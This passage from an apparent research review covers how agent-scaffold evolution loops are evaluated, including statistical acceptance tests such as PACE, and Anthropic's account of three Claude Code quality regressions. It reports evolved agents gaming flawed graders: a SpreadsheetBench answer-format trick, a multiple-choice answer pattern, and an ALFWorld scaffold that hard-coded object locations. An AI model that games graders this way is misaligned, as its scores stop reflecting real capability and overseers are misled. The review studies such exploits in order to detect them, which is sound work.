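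A one-sentence instruction can be a real improvement. On PUPA, which tests whether a model keeps private details out of requests to other services, a rule against copying such details recovered the whole gain, and the researchers found no fault in the grader. But they found faults in the evaluations on eight of the 12 benchmarks. When they repaired those evaluations and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

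In SpreadsheetBench, the grader supplied with one method did not recalculate formulas, so it read every formula as an empty cell. With GPT-5.4 nano, the original agent scored 33.5% and the evolved agent 64.6%, but the original agent scored 62.5% when given only the rule to write finished values and never formulas. With a grader that recalculated formulas, the original agent scored 58.0% and the evolved agent 64.7%. In LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, 85 questions included the option that a stronger result than the one listed could be proved, and that option was correct in all of them.

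Size explains why the loop finds such flaws. Writing values was worth about 30 points under the faulty grader but only about 6 under the repaired one, where it still helped because the recalculation software could not handle some functions. SkillOpt-Lite's selector compares single scores on 39 validation tasks and accepts a lead of at least 2 points. Judging from the noise on the full test set, a comparison of two such scores has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The chance that the selector accepts a change is then roughly:

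| True effect of the change | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 6 points worse | 13% |
| No effect | 40% |
| 6 points better | 75% |
| 30 points better | almost 100% |

All eight SkillOpt-Lite trials that the researchers describe found the rule under the faulty grader. Only 2 of the 12 agents that evolved under the repaired grader kept the behaviour.

The selector favours large gains, so it can also find real improvements when they are large. On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness and AHE raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and changing that one setting gained 29 points. Smaller real gains from better searching remained on two other benchmarks, with 5 to 8 points on HotpotQA (question answering) and 8 to 13 on HoVer (checking factual claims). As the researchers say, the audit therefore doesn't show that evolved agents contain nothing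 of value. They also wrote each rule after reading the evolved instructions, so their results show that one rule is enough to produce the gain, but not that the agent needed that particular rule.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gains differently. They give the original scaffold as much computing as the evolved one uses, to see how much extra computing alone would achieve. They also disable any shortcuts they find in the evolved scaffold and measure how far its score falls. In 21 experiments with significant gains on the tasks used for evolution, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. One evolved ALFWorld scaffold solved every task without calling the model, because its 503 lines of code contained the usual locations of 47 kinds of object.

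Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut in ALFWorld's evaluation, while Ding and colleagues attribute 98% of Meta-Harness's gains on ALFWorld to shortcuts, but the two teams mean different things by the word. For example, a table of where mugs usually are doesn't exploit a grading error and works on new ALFWorld tasks, but it would be useless in a kitchen with a different layout. The part of the gain that Ding and colleagues can't explain is only an upper limit on real improvement. In two SWE-bench experiments, they left the whole gain unexplained, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks.

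### Does evolution beat simply trying again?

A loop makes many attempts at its tasks, so a fair test gives the original agent as many. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AHE with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models and a budget of five rounds. When no test results were available, the original agent averaged 68.2% and the evolved agent 67.4%. The original agent averaged 72.3% when it chose among five of its own attempts. When each method could use the hidden tests to pick its best of five attempts, evolution reached 79.0%, five independent attempts 82.0%, and five successive revisions 87.1%.

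They also evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using another 10, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average gain was 0.0 points. With so few tasks and only two runs per model, a noise floor like the one Zeng and colleagues measured would make the 95% interval about ±6 points, even ignoring τ. The result rules out the large gains that some papers report, but not a gain of the median published size.

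The result was the opposite on games. In ARC-AGI-3, where the agent must discover the rules of unfamiliar games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its scaffold while playing raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. The score rose in 19 of the 25 games and fell in four, a split very unlikely to be due to chance. Gains on a second set of games were smaller, at about 6 and 4 points for two models. These agents adapted to one game at a time with constant feedback, so the experiments don't show that evolution produces a scaffold that works elsewhere.

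### Do the gains add up over time?

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) optimized an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, tested it on those and ten new ones, and then optimized it again on all 22. They work at RELAI, whose product RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

| Method | 22 tasks, after the first round | 22 tasks, after the second round |
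|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 72.7% | 77.3% |

They conclude that gains compounded only when the loop guarded against such losses. The idea is sensible, but each agent made only two attempts per task, or 44 in all. RELAI-VCL gained two successes in the second round, and GEPA had one fewer than the original agent after the first. The paper reports one trial of each method, so readers can't tell how much another trial would differ. GEPA's prompt is better evidence that the method overfitted. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and much of it consisted of lessons about particular tasks.

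*Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Over 20 rounds, an agent gained 42.1 points when the program that improves it also learned, compared with 21.2 when that program stayed fixed. Selection bias can also accumulate over that many rounds, so such gains are convincing only if researchers rescore each version after choosing it.

Agents that keep every lesson, with no selector, have a related problem. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks, with three runs of each. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. Coin flips would produce 17 or more about 3% of the time, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share baselines, so this is moderate evidence that memory amplifies early luck.

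The order of the tasks mattered more. On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points (p = 0.23) when the tasks ran in their default order, roughly from easy to hard, but lost 4.5 points on average when the researchers shuffled them. Some of its memories contained advice to use programming interfaces, though the agent could use only a browser. When the researchers gave clearer information to the program that writes the memories, they recovered 31% of the loss. A company's customers won't send their requests in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide to real use.

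### Acceptance tests for self-changing agents

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each acceptance as a statistical test that stays valid however often the selector looks at the results. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the problems that one version solves and the other does not. The selector starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the new version at each of these problems, so the money grows by half after a win and halves after a loss. The selector accepts the change when the money reaches 20.

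If the new version is no better, these bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the selector can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without the extra false alarms that repeated checking normally causes.

ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen models that evolved their prompts for school mathematics, with 40 validation problems. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 changes per trial. On a separate set of problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no gain, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points overall. PACE accepted less than one change per trial. When the proposer could make one large, real improvement, PACE accepted it and nothing else. An ordinary paired test did about as well in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring paired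 evidence. PACE's advantage over the ordinary test is that it can stop early.

However, PACE misses small improvements. It needs at least eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one loss, for its total to reach 20. With 40 problems each attempted once, it can't accept a new version that scores less than 20 percentage points higher. More problems don't always help. Because PACE bets half the money each time, the total tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. An update that gains 65 tasks and loses 50 wins only 57%. Smaller bets would let PACE detect such improvements, but more slowly.

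The guarantee also covers one candidate at a time, so a loop that tries 100 useless changes may still accept about five. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that divides a fixed error budget over all future changes, giving each one a smaller share. This limits the chance of any false acceptance, but the paper does not prove the whole system safe when the proposer learns from earlier decisions. ZayxShawn found that a correction across rounds could be strict enough to reject the real improvement. *SAGE* (2026) applies a similar paired test to changes in skills.

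No such gate protects against a faulty grader. The SpreadsheetBench rule, worth 30 points, would pass any of these tests quickly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, even without noise, every accepted change can raise the number of tasks an agent solves within a time limit while lowering the number it can solve at all. Developers need to check the grader before they start the loop, since the loop will favor changes that exploit the grader's mistakes.

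### Testing the parts separately

Zeng and colleagues suggest testing proposers and selectors separately, as they did with their two sets of 100 skills. A proposer's score is the quality of the best of its K proposals, and a selector's score is the quality of its pick from a fixed set. These separate scores can show which part limits a method's performance when the overall scores are too noisy to compare. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) proposes another division, between models that write useful changes and models that benefit from them.

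Zeng and colleagues also suggest measuring intermediate steps, such as whether the agent runs a test after editing a file. One such measure, the share of checks whose error messages the agent can see, had 13 to 57 times less variance than passing or failing the task. They recommend these measures for diagnosis rather than selection. With GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, AHE lowered the rate of testing after edits by 18 points without detectably changing the share of tasks solved.

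How far the hypothesis extends is uncertain. The tests of proposals and selectors used only Terminal-Bench and skills for one model, and the repeated scoring of whole trials covered two methods and two models. Future models may be less noisy, although the three models tested on Terminal-Bench all had a median σ of 3.5 to 4.0 points.

Program search may avoid much of the problem. The loop evolves a program that does the task itself, such as code for a graphics chip or a player for an Atari game, and a fixed test scores it. The same program gets the same or nearly the same score each time, and rerunning it takes little compute. Zeng and colleagues note that gains in this field have accumulated steadily, but their experiments don't cover it. Deterministic scoring removes most of σ but doesn't fix flaws in the grader. For example, incomplete tests inflated scores on KernelBench, a benchmark for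 graphics-chip code.

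## A case from a deployed product: three separate changes to Claude Code

Developers also change agents by hand, often while customers are using them. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists new versions of its coding product Claude Code on April 17 and 18, 2026. That spring, many users complained that the product had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API, which developers use to call the models directly.

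| Change | In effect | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly discarded | March 26 – April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 – April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using the new prompt |

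Anthropic made the first change because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen.

The second change was a cost-saving measure with a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every request, so the model can see why it made earlier choices. The servers keep recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but they drop it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug removed it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The agent became forgetful and repetitive. The missing text also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

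The third change added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final reply.

### Why it looked like one general decline

Only the first two changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7. During those 12 days, a user on the default setting who returned to a session after a long break had both problems, while one who had set the effort to high and worked without a break had neither. When Anthropic restored the old default, the first user got better reasoning, but the agent could still be forgetful for three more days. Anthropic added the brevity instruction six days after the second problem ended, so users who had just seen an improvement saw another decline.

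Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. There are always some dissatisfied users, and a fault that affects few sessions barely changes the overall rate of dissatisfaction. Suppose that 30% of sessions normally disappoint the user, and a fault raises this to 50% in the 5% of sessions that have been idle. The overall rate rises only from 30% to 31%.

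Other explanations were plausible. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which users come to expect more and notice more flaws. A user's project may also grow over the same weeks, which makes each new task harder even if the agent stays the same.

### How Anthropic isolated the causes

Before release, Anthropic's tests of lower effort showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it decided the shorter waits were worth the loss in quality. Users disagreed, and most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic had misjudged how much the loss mattered, and a more precise benchmark score would not have corrected this.

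The caching fault went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and benchmark attempts seldom pause that long. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the servers queued messages for staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, including those engineers used to test the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it could see all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

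Ordinary software tests can miss such problems in other products too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared releases of the coding agent Qwen Code and found that the share of tasks solved, the tokens used and the number of tool calls changed substantially, even though the releases passed their automated tests.

The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed single prompt lines to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it.

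That figure is hard to interpret without an error bar or a number of runs. At a noise floor of 1.5 points, detecting such a drop reliably takes about four runs with each prompt. Choosing the one evaluation that showed a drop may also have exaggerated its size, although a similar drop in two models makes chance alone a less likely explanation. Anthropic adds that the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so its effect might be larger or smaller in a different prompt. Still, removing one line takes little effort, so fairly weak evidence was enough to justify it.

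Anthropic then changed its process so that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), with further line-by-line ablations. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might reduce quality will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

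These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. In July, Willison (2026) asked in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* how the team knows that a prompt change is an improvement. Cat Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team had begun turning common complaints into tests of behaviour, such as whether the agent stops partway through a job to ask whether to continue.

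### What outsiders could detect

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo had Opus 4.6 analyse logs of her team's own work, with 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the number of files the agent read for each one it edited:

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit |
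|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match Anthropic's three causes. But the dates fit poorly. The largest fall came in the second period, and 19 of that period's 23 days were before the first change. All three periods ended before the caching fault began.

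Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed to another change in a reply on Hacker News. When Opus 4.6 launched on February 9, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. Cherny also warned that Claude Code now hid the model's reasoning from stored logs, which could mislead anyone analyzing them. The hidden reasoning can't explain the table, which counts reads and edits. Cherny examined five sessions from another user and found that all their requests had used high effort, but that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Five sessions are few, but they suggest that Anthropic's list of three causes may be incomplete.

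Laurenzo's logs aren't enough to identify the cause either. Her team had started running many more agents at once, and between February and March requests to the model grew 80-fold while the number of prompts people typed stayed about the same. The kind of work may have changed along with the product.

A fixed daily benchmark avoids that problem because the tasks don't change with the user's project. MarginLab, an independent group, runs Claude Code on 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change in pass rate needed for statistical significance:

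| Attempts | Period | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One day | 13.8 points |
| 350 | One week | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | 2.3 points |

The brevity instruction was in place for about four days, or 200 attempts. With that many attempts, the threshold for a significant change would have been about 7 points. Detecting a 3-point drop with 80% probability would take about 2,200 attempts, or more than six weeks. These figures use the binomial formula, which is too strict if the tracker repeats the same tasks. But anyone who checks for a significant change every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month.

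The tracker was well suited to detecting the change in default effort, which lasted almost five weeks, if it left that setting at its default. It probably could not have detected the caching fault, because its sessions are unlikely to sit idle. It always uses the latest Claude Code release and the best available model, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so the model and the prompt changed together on April 16. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown, who runs another tracker, reports a typical pass rate of about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models and does not give the daily sample size, but a gain anywhere near 11 points would easily hide a loss of 3 points.

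Some of the public evidence was wrong. In April, the makers of the BridgeBench test announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one error. The retest apparently took place between April 10 and April 16, when none of the three changes was in effect.

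### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the previous summer, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Those faults were in the servers that run the models.

| Fault | Period in 2025 | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for much longer inputs | From August 5, with a fix on September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
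| Wrong tokens, such as Thai characters in English replies | August 25 – September 2 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler fault that could discard the likeliest token | Late August – September 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first fault shows that an average success rate can barely change even when a problem affects many users. If all of the 0.8% of misdirected requests had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by at most 0.8 points. With a noise floor of 1.5 points, an evaluator would need about 55 runs before and after to detect that drop reliably. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected, partly because a routine change on August 29 sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

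As in 2026, one change had concealed another. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024, and the compiler fault stayed hidden until they removed the workaround. Anthropic admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production servers. Such tests could catch a misdirected request, but they might miss a fault that appears only when a Claude Code user returns after an hour.

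### How far one company's account can go

The 2026 account is good evidence that separate changes can look like one decline, and that engineers can sometimes tell them apart afterwards. Anthropic had access to the code, the release dates and the settings, and it could reproduce the caching fault and remove it. The explanation for that fault is convincing even without a benchmark score.

The account gives much weaker evidence about the size of each effect. Anthropic published one number, for the brevity instruction on one evaluation, and none for the other two changes. Readers can't work out the missing figures by comparing complaints before and after each reversal, because publicity also affects how many people complain.

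The case also doesn't show how often this happens. Companies are most likely to investigate and publish when complaints are loud, so a change that lowers scores by 2 points without attracting much notice may never be explained. Investigations also don't always find a clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked into similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The team moved all staff to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 optional settings that were complicating the search, and tested different versions and types of hardware. It found no single large cause but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a fault that made replies switch language in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions had also become long enough for Codex to summarise the history, which lowers its accuracy, so some of the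 decline may have come from changes in use.

### Staged rollouts and randomised tests

In a staged rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users, watches for trouble, and then extends it to more. This limits the harm if something goes wrong, but it doesn't necessarily show what the change did. If the first group consists of staff or volunteers, they may differ from other users, and comparing the same users before and after the change includes the effects of everything else that changed that week. Anthropic already used small first groups in 2025 and still missed the server faults.

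A randomised test, or A/B test, assigns users or sessions by chance to the old or new version during the same period. News coverage, busy servers and other releases then affect both groups about equally. A company can test several changes at once if it randomises each one separately. In March 2026, Anthropic could have assigned sessions independently to high or medium effort and to the old or new handling of idle sessions. Comparing the four resulting groups would have shown the effect of each change and their interaction.

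The developers of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, run live tests of this kind. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) explains that they usually assign each conversation separately, which gives more independent data than assigning each user. When two changes must not interact, the developers test them on separate slices of traffic, but this can't show what happens when both changes reach the same person. For Claude Code, measuring some effects would also require assignment by user, because usage counts toward limits across sessions.

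A randomised test can still miss a fault that affects few sessions. In the earlier example, where disappointing sessions rise from 30% to 31% overall, the company needs about 33,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it compares only sessions that have been idle for an hour, where the share rises from 30% to 50%, it needs about 90 idle sessions in each group, which it can get from about 1,800 sessions of all kinds. This comparison is fair because the sessions became idle before the change could affect them. But the engineers have to think of checking idle sessions in advance, or search through many subgroups and correct for the extra comparisons.

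Live traffic has no hidden tests, so companies have to judge success by ratings, by whether people keep using the product, or by signs such as users undoing the agent's edits. A shorter reply might please users at first but take up more of their time later. Live tests also take work to run. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, describe the effort needed to diagnose anomalies and faulty configurations in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*. They use an AI agent to help with this, but leave the statistics to fixed methods and the launch decision to people.

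A company can combine the two approaches by choosing the first 5% of users at random, keeping another random 5% on the old version for comparison, and extending the change only if the gap between them is acceptable. It should also record which other experiments each session belongs to, since an unrelated experiment hid the caching fault from Anthropic's engineers. Nobody would have thought to test the load-balancing change of August 2025 this way, because nobody expected it to affect quality. Continuous checks on the live product protect better against changes of that kind.
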